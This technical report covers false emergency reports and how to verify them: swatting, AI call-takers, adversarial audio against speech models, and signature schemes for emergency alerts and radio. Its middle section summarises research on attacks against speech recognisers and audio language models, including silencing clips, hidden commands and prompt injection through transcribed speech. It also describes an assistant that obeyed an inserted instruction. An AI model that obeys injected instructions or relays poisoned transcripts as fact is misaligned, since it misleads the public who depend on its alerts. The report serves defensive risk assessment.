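Many centres have no written procedure for calls that may be fabricated. The one-page guide in APCO and PSTA's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* tells staff to question further, verify, notify a supervisor and document the call. This advice is sound but lacks detail, such as how long to spend on questions before dispatching. APCO and PSTA found that staff with swatting training felt more confident in spotting inconsistencies, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. Neither APCO and PSTA nor the FBI give figures for how many hoaxes the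 recommended steps catch or how many genuine calls those steps delay.

### AI on the phone line

The AI products now in call centres differ in how close they come to starting a response:

- **Transcription, translation and summary.** A call-taker still talks to the caller, but the summary may make the report sound more certain than the call did.
- **Sorting.** Redirecting a caller can delay a genuine emergency or move a hoax along, but another person or system then has to handle the call.
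- **Answering.** On non-emergency lines such as those in Lake County and Salt Lake County, the AI talks to callers without a person on the line at first.

Keeping AI off the 911 line doesn't fully protect it from swatting calls, because swatters often call police non-emergency numbers instead. The Center for Internet Security says the callers who targeted the University of South Carolina and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill did this, and a police lieutenant quoted by WUWM in 2023 described the same tactic. An AI that answers routine calls about noise and parked cars may therefore be the first to receive a report of a mass shooting.

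Transferring a possibly fabricated emergency call to a person immediately protects genuine callers who picked the wrong number and keeps the decision to send police with a human. But if the dispatcher receives the caller along with a tidy summary, the summary may leave out the hesitations, changed answers and scripted delivery that might have exposed a hoax. The dispatcher should therefore be able to hear the original audio and should question the caller afresh.

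An AI that could open an incident by itself would be a more serious risk, because a false story would only have to pass the software's checks before police set out. The radio traffic that followed would make the story look confirmed. An assessor should ask the supplier to demonstrate which actions the system can take without human involvement, including after a software update, during a staff shortage and when nobody answers a transferred call.

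AI that compares calls across many centres might also help by detecting patterns that no single call-taker would hear. Callers in the 2025 wave repeated a script, for example, and the Torswats voice barely changed between calls. APCO and PSTA recommend decision-support tools for suspected hoaxes, but they report no tests of such tools and no results on how AI call-takers handle false reports.

Until suppliers publish such tests, a centre has to run its own, on a copy of the system that cannot dispatch anyone or reach the public. The test calls should include both genuine emergencies and hoaxes, with callers who are calm, confused, whispering or using a speech device. The centre should count delayed genuine calls and accepted hoaxes separately, because a single accuracy score could hide a dangerous number of delays. The sample also needs to be large. If the system delays none of 300 genuine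 calls, the true delay rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

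## Testing speech recognition against adversarial audio

Adversarial audio causes errors in the speech model through small changes to the sound that listeners may not notice, whereas swatters and radio intruders rely on words that people can hear and believe. In laboratories, such changes have worked more than 90% of the time against some recent models, but no false alert from a scanner app has been linked to them.

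### The definition in symbols

Suppose x is a recording, stored as a long list of numbers that trace the sound wave, and f is the speech model, so that f(x) is the transcript. The attacker looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x + δ is the altered recording, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. The first condition requires the transcript to change. The second keeps the change to the recording small, since otherwise an attacker could replace it with different speech. An attacker who wants a particular transcript y* needs f(x + δ) = y*, which is harder. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) gives the definition in nearly the same form.

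Many researchers measure size by the largest change to any single number in the recording. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, point out that this matches human hearing poorly, and use the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of x / energy of δ)

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the change, and at 30 decibels it has 1,000 times, so a higher figure means a quieter change. The figure alone can't determine whether a person would notice the change, because speech can cover a change that would be obvious in a pause.

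Some newer attacks only loosely fit the definition of adversarial audio. Liu and colleagues leave the speech unchanged and play a separate sound, about a second long, just before it. People can hear the sound but may ignore it because it resembles a phone notification or a car horn.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces words the attacker chose. Garbled text is more likely to make an alerting system miss a real emergency than report a false one, so results from targeted attacks are much more useful for judging the risk of false alarms.

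Most researchers assume that the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate which changes to the audio will affect it. An attacker without the parameters can develop the changes on a similar model and try them on the real one. Researchers call it transfer when the changes work on both. Secrecy offers little protection to a scanner app built on Whisper, because OpenAI has published the model.

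Results also depend on how the sound reaches the model. Feeding in a file preserves every detail of the change, while playing the file through a loudspeaker into a microphone adds echo and noise that can wipe out the change. Finally, a change may work on only one recording, or it may be universal, meaning it works on recordings the attacker has never heard. An attack on live speech has to be universal or adapt very quickly, because the attacker can't know what the speaker will say next.

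### From 2018 to the silencing of Whisper

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which set the pattern for later work, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a leading speech model at the time, transcribed them as phrases the two had chosen. The attack worked every time when the model received the audio as a file but never when the audio was played through the air, according to Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018). Trivial modifications to the sound undid the quietest alterations, and Carlini and Wagner needed about 15 decibels more distortion, or roughly 30 times the power, for an alteration to survive MP3 compression.

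In the same year, CommanderSong showed that voice commands hidden in songs could work through the air. Yakura and Sakuma report that only 2.2% of the study's listeners realised the lyrics had changed, though about 65% noticed abnormal noise. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) achieved 100% success on full sentences with changes that human listeners confirmed were effectively inaudible, but they only simulated the effects of a room.

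In 2024, Liu and colleagues silenced Whisper with a universal 0.64-second clip. Placed before any speech, the clip made the model return an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. The group tested this only with audio files. In an alerting system, such an attack could suppress a real alert rather than trigger a false one. A genuine report of a shooting would produce no transcript and no alert, and users would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

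### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers both speech recognisers and audio language models, which take in sound directly and can answer questions about it or act on it. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played altered recordings aloud to wav2vec 2.0, an open speech model. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested whether compressing altered speech removes the changes. They passed the speech through several codecs, programs that shrink audio and rebuild it.

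Two other papers attack audio language models. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides instructions in speech, music and other sounds. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) looks for a single change that would work on any recording.

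| Study | Target | Route to the model | Result | Evidence on audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 13 open speech recognisers | Files | A chosen sentence appeared at the start of 97.6% of transcripts. On eight of the models, chosen text replaced the whole transcript in 84% to nearly 100% of trials | None for this version |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of the 13 | Loudspeaker 10 or 20 cm from the microphone indoors; also tested in a car | 91.5% and 89.5% for the same two aims | Listeners rated the sounds less natural than real ones |
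| Protopopov | wav2vec 2.0 | Loudspeaker | The chosen transcript appeared in 0% to 40% of plays | Still audible as noise |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0, untargeted | Files | Word errors rose from 2% to 35.6% at best | No listeners; changes held to 20 decibels |
| Prescott and colleagues | Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, untargeted | Files, with and without compression | Whisper's word errors rose from 5% to 38%, but only to between 9% and 20% when compression followed an attack that ignored it | Computed measures only |
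| Chen and colleagues | 13 audio language models | Files | The intended misbehaviour occurred in 79% to 96% of trials on average | Computed measures only |
| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model | Files | The chosen words appeared for 73% to 93% of recordings on average | No listeners |

Liu and colleagues' success with sounds played through the air is the most worrying result for ordinary microphones, but the attacker's loudspeaker was favourably placed, within about a hand's width of the target. In a moving car, the success rate fell to between 73% and 83%. Listeners rated the sounds 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for genuine background sounds, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong, even if they would not have guessed what.

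In one demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the inserted words. This is evidence that a sound made for one speech model can fail on another. Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that people would not notice the attack, but Zoom's transcription also comes from a speech model, so it doesn't show what a person would hear.

Xie and colleagues attacked live speech by using a language model to predict what the speaker would say next and help shape the interference. They reported a headline error rate of 35.6%, assuming the interference was ready instantly. In practice, their system took 0.6 seconds on average, and with delays of half a second or a second the error rate was between 11% and 21%.

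The interference had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper, which it had not been built for. But Liu and colleagues built a sound for that same version and replaced its transcript in 99.6% of trials. When an attack fails to transfer to a model, we learn little about how well that model would resist an attack built for it.

The results of Chen and colleagues were also uneven. Their attack worked 15% to 42% of the time on an older model, SpeechGPT, and 14% to 98% of the time on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, depending on the agent and the attack's aim. The researchers sent the commercial agents only clips that had already worked on a model of their own. They based the word "imperceptible" in their title on calculated scores and did not test the clips on human listeners. Their method also adds a slight echo, but they compared each altered clip with an original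 that already had an echo, so the scores don't measure how noticeable the echo is.

Ziv and colleagues needed access only to the encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper. If a system's encoder is public, keeping the rest of the system private may therefore protect it less than the operator expects.

### Spoken words as instructions

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which requires no hidden change to the sound. In this attack, someone places an instruction in material that the model should treat only as information, and the model follows it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with speech. They asked models to summarise documents containing instructions to use an unrelated tool, such as one that transfers money, and presented each document as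 text or as synthetic speech.

| Model | Attack success as text | Attack success as speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Spoken content can act as an instruction, though less often than written content. Zhang and colleagues think this is because developers train models to follow instructions mostly through text. The speech figures may be too low, because they come from a fixed set of attack wordings. When the researchers presented documents as images, the fixed wordings never worked on GPT-5.4 mini, but attackers who could keep adjusting their wording reached a 17.8% success rate.

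Two scanner apps, Reid's Blotter and the hobbyist's incident map, transcribe the radio and then pass the transcript to a language model. Anything said on the channel therefore reaches the model as text, the form that models obeyed more often in the comparison. In the text version of this test, the attack's success rate across ten models ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so operators need to test the exact model they use and test again after changing it.

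Liu and colleagues showed how an attack on a speech model can affect the systems that use its transcript. They made a voice assistant's speech model insert an instruction to answer wrongly, and the assistant named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. In a note-taking app, an inserted sentence said that next week's meeting was cancelled, and the AI-written summary repeated this as fact. The app had accurately summarised a false transcript, without following any inserted instruction. This kind of failure is probably more likely in a scanner app, where the language model is used to describe what was said. These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

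*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions, dismisses plainly spoken instructions as easy for people to hear and ineffective in complex sound environments. The point about people is fair for a conversation between a user and an assistant, but weaker for an alerting system, where the only people who hear the channel may not know that software is acting on it.

Limiting what the model can do helps more than instructing it to be careful. Chen and colleagues found that a warning in the model's instructions made little difference to most of their attacks, and a model that checked its own answers caught only 28%. On a task that involved reading a calendar and then sending an email, one model often requested the user's confirmation before sending, and the attack success rate fell to 59%. An operator can build this confirmation step into the software, so that the language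 model's output cannot publish an alert or change its severity without a separate check.

### Gunshot detectors and other sound classifiers

Some systems classify sounds without transcribing words, for example to tell a gunshot from a car backfiring. Researchers have fooled these models too. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) reports four types of attack on five models trained on the same dataset. Only a small percentage of the altered sounds that fooled one model also fooled another.

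*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) covers both attacks and a defence. One of its three datasets has 8,732 short city sounds in ten classes, including gunshots, sirens and jackhammers. A gunshot detector deployed on a street may also compare the arrival times at several microphones, or have a person review each detection. Neither study included such checks, so they show that the underlying type of model can fail, but not how often an installed detector would.

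### How far the results carry over to monitored radio

None of these studies tested adversarial audio on a police or fire channel. Yakura and Sakuma came closest, broadcasting altered music over FM radio to a portable receiver in the same room and recording its loudspeaker's output. They tried six combinations of music and target phrase, and for each one they produced a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase in all ten plays.

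The changes were fairly strong, and in the most extreme case nearly as powerful as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, noticed something abnormal. None of them could make out the target phrase, and no more than 8% picked the right one even when given a list of eight. Several blamed the sound quality, and one compared it to a bad phone connection. People on a police channel are used to bad sound quality, so they might be even less suspicious.

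In other respects the experiment is weak evidence about public-safety radio. DeepSpeech is long out of date, and music would be suspicious on a dispatch channel. Broadcast FM carries a much wider range of pitches than a police voice channel does. A digital police radio compresses speech heavily, and a volunteer's feed may compress it again for the internet. Each step discards the kind of detail that a hidden change consists of.

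Prescott and colleagues provide the best measurements of how compression affects these attacks, although they tested no codecs designed for two-way radio. When the attack changed the audio by the same small amount, Whisper made errors in 38% of words without compression, about 19% with the common codecs MP3 and Opus, and 9% to 11% with three newer codecs based on neural networks. But MP3 and Opus raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 under attack from 10% to about 17%, presumably because they damaged the speech as well as the attack. Much of the newer codecs' benefit also disappeared when the researchers designed the attack to account for the codec.

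*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) notes that lost data and compression on telephone lines can cancel a small change to the audio, but predicts that a change designed to account for the codec would survive. The paper's attacks target software that checks whether a caller's voice is genuine, so they bear only indirectly on transcripts of emergency calls. Ziv and colleagues succeeded on 78% to 98% of the telephone-style recordings they tested. However, they added the change to the finished recordings, so the altered audio never passed through a telephone line that might have removed it.

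The effect of noise is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues observed that steady background noise barely affected their attack, while short clicks and claps noticeably weakened it, and radio traffic is full of clicks. But noise also makes the speech model less accurate. With clean laboratory recordings, the models in these studies started with word error rates of about 2% to 5%, compared with 33% for the longer transmissions in the Indiana prototype. An attacker might find it easier to cause an error in a less accurate model, but harder to make it produce one exact phrase.

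A real radio channel probably makes a targeted attack considerably harder, at least for someone who hasn't prepared for that channel. How much harder won't be known until someone measures it. The protection also applies only to sound that passes through the radio. If an intruder controls the feed between the receiver and the app, the altered audio arrives as a file, much as it does in the laboratory.

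### Clear false speech or hidden changes

There are strong reasons to worry mainly about clear false speech. It can work without any flaw in the model, and intruders on police radio have already used it to fool trained responders. Hidden changes to the audio require the same access to the channel, plus technical skill, and must survive transmission. An attacker who has that access and only wants a false alert gains little from the extra work.

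The opposing argument is that people listening to the channel are a safeguard, and that changes to the audio that listeners can't hear bypass it. Dispatchers can question a shooting that they hear an intruder report, but they wouldn't hear one that appears only in an app's transcript. The alert would then spread until somebody compared it with the recording.

A reviewer can easily detect a hidden change by playing the clip and comparing it with the alert. This check doesn't expose a plain lie, because the recording matches the alert. Human review before publication therefore works better against hidden changes than against plain lies, even though hidden changes are meant to defeat it, but only if the reviewer listens to the clip and doesn't just read the transcript.

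Human review does not catch silencing attacks, because reviewers see only the alerts that the system proposes, and a transmission with no transcript never reaches them. When users rely on a system to warn them of danger, this may be the most important reason to take adversarial audio seriously. An operator can look for silenced transmissions by checking a sample of those that contain speech but produced little or no text. This check would also find ordinary faults.

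For most scanner apps, then, clear false speech deserves a larger share of the security budget than adversarial audio. Adversarial audio matters more for a system that publishes without a human listener, takes files from people the operator doesn't know, or lets a language model act on what it receives. It could also become a higher priority if somebody demonstrates a reliable attack over a real public-safety channel.

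### What a sound robustness test reports

A supplier may say that its model "resists adversarial audio" after testing it only against a weak attack. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, an attack raised Whisper's word error rate to 77% at one size of change to the audio. When they added a neural codec as a defence and attacked through it with a standard method, the error rate was only about 7%. That result overstated the codec's protection because the standard method worked poorly through the codec, and a better method produced substantially more errors at the same size of change.

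A useful report describes the strongest attack the testers could build against the whole system, including its filters and compression, and explains why they believe it was strong. One sign of a weak attack is that a more restricted attack beats it. Xie and colleagues found that their live attack, which used a language model to guess the upcoming words, did more damage than a standard attack with access to the entire recording. They credit the model's guesses. But more information should never make the best possible attack weaker, so the standard attack was probably far from the best possible.

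The report should also include a control with random noise of the same size. Prescott and colleagues found that noise left Whisper's error rate at about 5%, while the attack raised it to 38%. Ziv and colleagues found that random noise never produced the chosen phrases. Without this control, a model that is only bad at handling poor sound can appear to have a security flaw. For the same reason, the report should show results on the unaltered recordings alongside the attack results.

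Small samples can make a recording seem more or less effective than it is. Protopopov played each recording ten times, and the best one worked four times. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A recording that failed all ten times could still work in a quarter of attempts. The number of trials matters as much as the percentage, and so does the number of different recordings, because repeated plays of one clip don't show whether another would work.

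For an alerting system, word error rate is the wrong final measure. The report should count the outcomes that matter to the public:

- false alerts, by severity, and how many of them the system would have published without a human check
- genuine emergencies that produced no alert, or a less serious one
- routine messages that the defence blocked or delayed
- alerts whose text contained an instruction or claim that the language model had picked up from the transcript

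Testers should check claims about audibility with human listeners, preferably people who know what the channel normally sounds like. They should first ask whether anything seems odd, then what words the listeners hear, as Yakura and Sakuma did, because the two answers can differ widely. A signal-to-noise ratio is also helpful, but it can't replace listeners.

Test audio must resemble what the system will receive. Clean audiobook recordings, which several of these studies used, are a poor substitute for a firefighter talking over a siren. An operator can take archived transmissions from its own channels, pass them through the same type of compression, and run them on a copy of the system that cannot send alerts, so nobody needs to transmit test audio on a live emergency channel. The test report should say which parts of the real path the test left out.

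## Verifying where the audio came from

A speech model that resists adversarial audio will still accurately transcribe an impostor's speech, so keeping impostors out requires authenticating the source. The evidence available for this varies widely by channel. An official alert sent over the internet can carry strong evidence of who sent it, while an analogue police channel carries none. Digital radio and telephone networks fall in between, but the evidence they provide often doesn't reach an automated alerting system.

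### How a station checks a signed alert

Suppose a county emergency office issues a flood warning in the CAP format. It sends the warning through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs for official alerts. A digital signature works as follows:

1. The sender's software computes a hash of the alert, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the expiry time produces a different hash.
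2. The software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the sender holds. The result is the signature, which travels with the alert.
3. A certificate tells the receiver whose signature it is. It names the sender and contains a public key, which can check signatures made with the private key but can't create them.
4. The station's equipment computes its own hash of the alert and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.
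5. The equipment also traces the certificate back to an organisation it already trusts, and confirms that nothing in that chain has expired.

IPAWS signs every alert it distributes, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), so stations can check them all with IPAWS's own certificate. They rely on IPAWS to have verified the county that sent the alert.

A valid signature shows that the alert came from the holder of the key and hasn't been changed since, but not that the emergency is real. In January 2018 a state employee in Hawaii sent a false missile warning through the official system, and it would have passed a signature check.

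A CAP alert may also link to a recording of the spoken warning on a website. CSRIC, a council of experts that advises the FCC on communications security, noted in 2018 that a secure web connection confirms which site supplied the recording, but not that the recording is the right one. It recommended including a hash of the recording in the signed alert. A station can then hash the file it downloads and reject it if the hashes differ, which gives the spoken words the same protection as the text.

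### The proposal to reject unsigned alerts

US federal regulations (eCFR) require stations to reject any CAP alert with an invalid signature but let them air one with no signature, so a forger would do better to omit the signature than to fake it. In June 2026 the FCC proposed making stations reject unsigned CAP alerts too. At the same time, it adopted password and patching requirements, which protect a station's equipment but don't protect the messages that the equipment receives.

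The FCC had decided against a universal requirement in 2018 because many state and local authorities were not yet using IPAWS or signing their alerts. That December, CSRIC recommended such a requirement. More than 2,000 authorities now use IPAWS, which requires signatures, and the FCC expects the change to be simple for stations because their equipment already checks signed alerts.

Two manufacturers of that equipment agree. Digital Alert Systems (2026) says its current devices have a setting that rejects unsigned alerts, so many customers would only need to confirm that it is on. It lists forgery, tampering and stale files among the dangers of unsigned alerts. Signatures would expose forgery and tampering, but a stale file with a valid signature would still pass unless the station also checked the dates.

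Sage Alerting Systems (2026), which logs every alert from the IPAWS feed, reports no signature errors since 2021. Earlier errors occurred when special characters changed in transit and altered the hash. The National Association of Broadcasters (2026) supports the proposal but wants the FCC to phase it in. It also wants each failed check logged and the operator notified, because a silent rejection could hide the loss of a genuine warning.

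The main difficulty is with alerts that don't pass through IPAWS. Some states and localities run their own CAP systems, and it is unclear how many of those send unsigned alerts. CSRIC had no direct information on this in 2018, and in 2026 Digital Alert Systems was still calling for an inventory. If such a system could not sign its alerts when the rule took effect, stations would reject its genuine evacuation orders. States could issue their own certificates, but stations and manufacturers would then have to keep track of them all. Sage Alerting Systems suggests letting authorities sign alerts with their IPAWS certificates and send them by any route.

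The best evidence on how often signature checks go wrong comes from the nationwide test of October 2023. Of 20,682 participants, 23 reported signature problems when they received the alert:

23 / 20,682 ≈ 0.11%

Digital Alert Systems adds that 17 stations reported signature problems with retransmission, and some of these may be the same stations. The low rate is reassuring about IPAWS, but it reflects one alert from an experienced signer. It is a poor guide to a county system signing alerts for the first time, where one wrong setting could make every station reject every alert. That risk justifies a transition period with tests, but not accepting unsigned alerts indefinitely.

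Reply comments were due on 29 September 2026, and the proposal still appeared to be pending in early December. FEMA held another nationwide test on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026). Participants have until 4 January 2027 to submit detailed data, which may show whether signature failures are still rare.

### The time it takes to sign audible tones

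Legacy EAS alerts have no signatures, and adding them is harder because every bit has to go out as sound. The eCFR's *EAS protocol* sets the data rate at 520.83 bits per second. Sending a 2,048-bit signature twice, so that a station has a second chance to receive it, takes

2 × 2,048 / 520.83 ≈ 7.9 seconds

CSRIC also allowed 24 bytes, or 192 bits, per copy for a key identifier and other overhead, which brings the total to

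2 × (2,048 + 192) / 520.83 ≈ 8.6 seconds

The delay adds up across relays. If three relays each add the full 8.6 seconds, the last audience hears the alert about 26 seconds later than it does today. The originator's own broadcast would add another 8.6 seconds, bringing the total to about 34 seconds.

The assumption that each relay adds the full amount is reasonable if every station has to receive the whole signature before sending it on. The FCC also assumes that each relay must create its own signature. CSRIC and Sage Alerting Systems disagree. A relay changes only the station's identifier in the header, so the signature can leave out that part and stations can pass the signature on unchanged. This would greatly reduce the number of private keys but save no airtime, because each relay still has to send the same bits.

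When a station converts a CAP alert into tones, it creates a new header that the CAP signature doesn't cover. Digital Alert Systems proposes that the station sign a statement that it checked the original alert. Sage Alerting Systems proposes that the CAP alert already include a signature for the tones, which leaves fewer keys to steal.

Both companies propose elliptic-curve signatures, which are much shorter than 2,048 bits, yet their time estimates differ widely:

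| Estimate | Design | One transmission | Three relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRIC | 2,048-bit signature, sent twice | 8.6 seconds | About 26 seconds |
| Digital Alert Systems | 512-bit signature in an 86-byte block, sent three times | 4 to 4.5 seconds | 12 to 13.5 seconds |
| Sage Alerting Systems | Elliptic-curve signature, repeated | 10 to 20 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |

Digital Alert Systems calculated its figure from an illustrative design. Sage Alerting Systems has tested a system like the one it describes, but calls its range only a starting point. Until somebody publishes measurements, a planner should allow for the longer delay. A half-minute delay could matter for a tornado, though it matters little for a flood expected in an hour. The FCC asks whether the signature could replace part of the attention signal (the loud tone before the announcement). This would recover some of the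 time.

The FCC also asks whether to prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break today's signature methods. Signatures that resist them may be too large for the legacy system. ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature. Sending a single copy at the legacy data rate would take about 37 seconds.

Signatures can also make a station reject a genuine alert. If static corrupts every copy of the signature, the station has to reject the alert even if the header arrived intact. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of corruption, a station would lose every copy 1% of the time with two copies and 0.1% of the time with three. The real benefit of repetition would be smaller, because static often comes in bursts that could corrupt several copies together.

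The largest obstacle to signing alerts is NOAA Weather Radio, the network on which the National Weather Service broadcasts its alerts. The Weather Service originates the vast majority of Emergency Alert System (EAS) alerts, and those it sends by radio are unsigned. As long as stations have to accept unsigned alerts, a forger can send one too. Sage Alerting Systems and the National Association of Broadcasters therefore expect little benefit from signing only the other alerts. Any new signal would also have to keep existing household weather radios working.

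In 2018 CSRIC could not identify any compromise of an over-the-air EAS transmission other than replays, and it doubted that the risk justified the cost. Signatures for legacy EAS are worth designing and testing now, but requiring them before the Weather Service can sign its own alerts would add delay for very little protection.

### The spoken announcement, replays and internet outages

A signature on a legacy alert would cover only the coded header. Sage Alerting Systems points out that the announcement that follows would be unprotected, so listeners could hear altered instructions after a valid header. Hashing the announcement would not help, because a hash has to match exactly and each relay changes the sound slightly through noise and processing. The recording linked from a CAP alert avoids this problem because it is a computer file, which can arrive unchanged.

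A recording of a genuine signed alert still contains a valid signature, so equipment also has to check the time. Legacy headers give the day and time but not the year, which makes an old recording harder to recognise. The FCC asks whether the signature could cover the year without adding it to the header, and Digital Alert Systems proposes sending the year alongside the signature. A full date can't identify a replay while the original alert is still in force, so equipment also has to keep a record of the alerts it has received.

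When the internet is down, a station can check a signature only if it has already downloaded the sender's current certificate. After Hurricane Ida in 2021, mobile phone sites in parts of Louisiana were down for up to three weeks, according to the National Association of Broadcasters. The FCC says certificates typically last a year, so if renewals are spread evenly, about 6% of senders would renew during a three-week outage (21 of 365 days). A station without the new certificate could reject a genuine warning during the kind of outage for which the FCC keeps legacy EAS.

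Issuing new certificates a month or two before the old ones expire would prevent most of these failures. It wouldn't help with stolen keys, because an offline station can't check whether the owner has cancelled a certificate. Digital Alert Systems recommends planning for failed certificates so that stations don't routinely fall back on unsigned alerts. During a long outage, stations could keep accepting recently expired certificates and warn the operator each time.

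### Police and fire radio

A Project 25 trunked system that authenticates its radios sends each radio a random number when the radio tries to join. The radio combines the number with its secret key and returns the result, which the system compares with its own calculation. Because the number changes each time, a recording of an earlier answer won't work.

A correct answer proves this only to the system. It adds no proof to the words themselves that a listener could check later.

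Encryption alone doesn't prove who sent a transmission. In *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt* (2011), Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues reported that Project 25 voice traffic had no cryptographic check of its origin, so radios could accept encrypted speech replayed by someone without the key. They also found that federal agents often transmitted unencrypted speech that they believed was protected. The study is old, so an assessor should ask the supplier how its current equipment handles replays. The assessor should also check whether radios on an encrypted channel still play unencrypted messages, because if they do, encryption won't stop them from playing an outsider's voice.

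TETRA, a digital radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries, mostly outside the United States, also has weaknesses. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that an ordinary computer could break one of its encryption methods. In 2025 the firm reported further flaws, some of which could let outsiders insert false traffic. Networks differ in which encryption methods they use and which fixes they have installed, so these findings are a reason to ask an operator about its network, but they don't prove that the network is vulnerable.

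Scanner apps outside the agency usually receive none of this evidence. An agency could change that by signing each recording as it leaves its system, with a note of whether the sending radio had authenticated itself. An app could then confirm that the audio came from the agency's system and that no volunteer or streaming company had altered it. On an analogue channel, though, the agency would also sign an intruder's transmissions.

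### Watermarks in aviation radio

Air traffic control still relies on analogue voice radio, and replacing the radios in every aircraft would take many years. In 2003, Hering, Hagmüller and Kubin proposed keeping the existing radios and hiding the aircraft's identity in the pilot's voice signal as a watermark. Listeners would hardly notice it, but equipment on the ground could read it and highlight the aircraft on the controller's screen. During the Melbourne hoaxes of 2016, such a system might have shown controllers that a supposed pilot's transmission carried no valid watermark.

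A fixed tag mainly prevents accidental confusion between aircraft, since an impostor could copy it from a recording. To resist a deliberate impostor, the tag must depend on a secret key and change with time, but a watermark can carry only a little data. At an assumed 100 bits per second, a 512-bit signature would take more than five seconds to send, which is longer than many messages between pilots and controllers. A short code based on a shared key would fit more easily, but every receiver that checks it would need the key.

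Only controllers with the right equipment could verify a watermark. It would identify the transmitter, not the person speaking, and it couldn't show that an instruction was safe or correct. Until nearly all aircraft used watermarks, a missing one would be weak evidence that a call was false. Watermarks are not standard in aviation radio, so systems that monitor these channels should not rely on them.

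### Caller ID authentication

Telephone networks in the United States use a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to make false caller ID easier to detect. The phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and states how much it knows:

- **Full attestation:** the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- **Partial attestation:** it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number.
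- **Gateway attestation:** it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the company that signed the call vouches for the number, to the stated degree. Whether the call-taker sees the result depends on the call centre's equipment, and the signature can disappear if the call crosses an older part of the telephone network.

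Even full attestation doesn't identify the person speaking or show that the voice is human, and a hoaxer with an ordinary phone account can get it legitimately. Attestation is probably most useful on police non-emergency lines, where many swatting calls arrive. Full attestation points investigators to a phone company that should know who the customer is. A weak or missing attestation is a reason to ask more questions but never to refuse help, because a genuine caller may be phoning through an old exchange or from a foreign number.

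### The dispute over encrypted police radio

Police departments usually encrypt their channels to stop people from listening. Open radio can help suspects evade arrest and expose the names, addresses and medical details of victims and witnesses. Encryption also keeps out false traffic, provided that the radios refuse unencrypted messages.

Journalists, scanner users and civil liberties groups object that encryption also removes a form of public oversight. Reporters use scanners to reach breaking news and to compare official accounts with what officers said at the time. Residents use them to learn about nearby emergencies before officials announce them. Once a channel is encrypted, the police decide what outsiders hear and when.

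Cities have tried several compromises. Chicago moved its police channels to encrypted radio and offered the public a stream with a 30-minute delay. Denver offered newsrooms access under a written agreement, but local media objected to the terms. Palo Alto, California, encrypted its main channel in 2021 and reopened it the next year. A 30-minute delay gives dispatchers time to expose a false message, but it also prevents an app that relies on the stream from warning people within minutes.

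Fear of eavesdropping is a better argument for encryption than fear of impostors. Preventing eavesdropping requires secrecy, but stopping impostors only requires authentication, and an authenticated message can still be public, as every signed CAP alert is. Keeping messages public can even help expose intruders, because outside listeners sometimes report them. But police radio has no signature that the public can check, so an agency with a persistent intruder may find that encryption is the closest available substitute.

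When an automated alerting system can no longer monitor an agency's channel, its operator should tell users which agency is affected. Otherwise, users may think an empty map means there are no incidents.

### Proof available on each channel

| Channel | Available proof | Who can check it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP alert with a valid signature | The alert came from the key holder and nobody has changed it | Any station with current certificates | Whether the emergency is real, and whether an authorised person used the key |
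| CAP alert without a signature | None in the message itself | Nobody | Who sent it, and whether anyone altered it |
| Legacy EAS, including NOAA Weather Radio | None at present; a future signature could cover the header | Nobody at present | Who sent the alert; even with a signature, whether the spoken words are genuine |
| Analogue police, fire or aviation radio | None beyond voice, call sign and context | People on the channel, by asking questions | Which radio transmitted, and who spoke |
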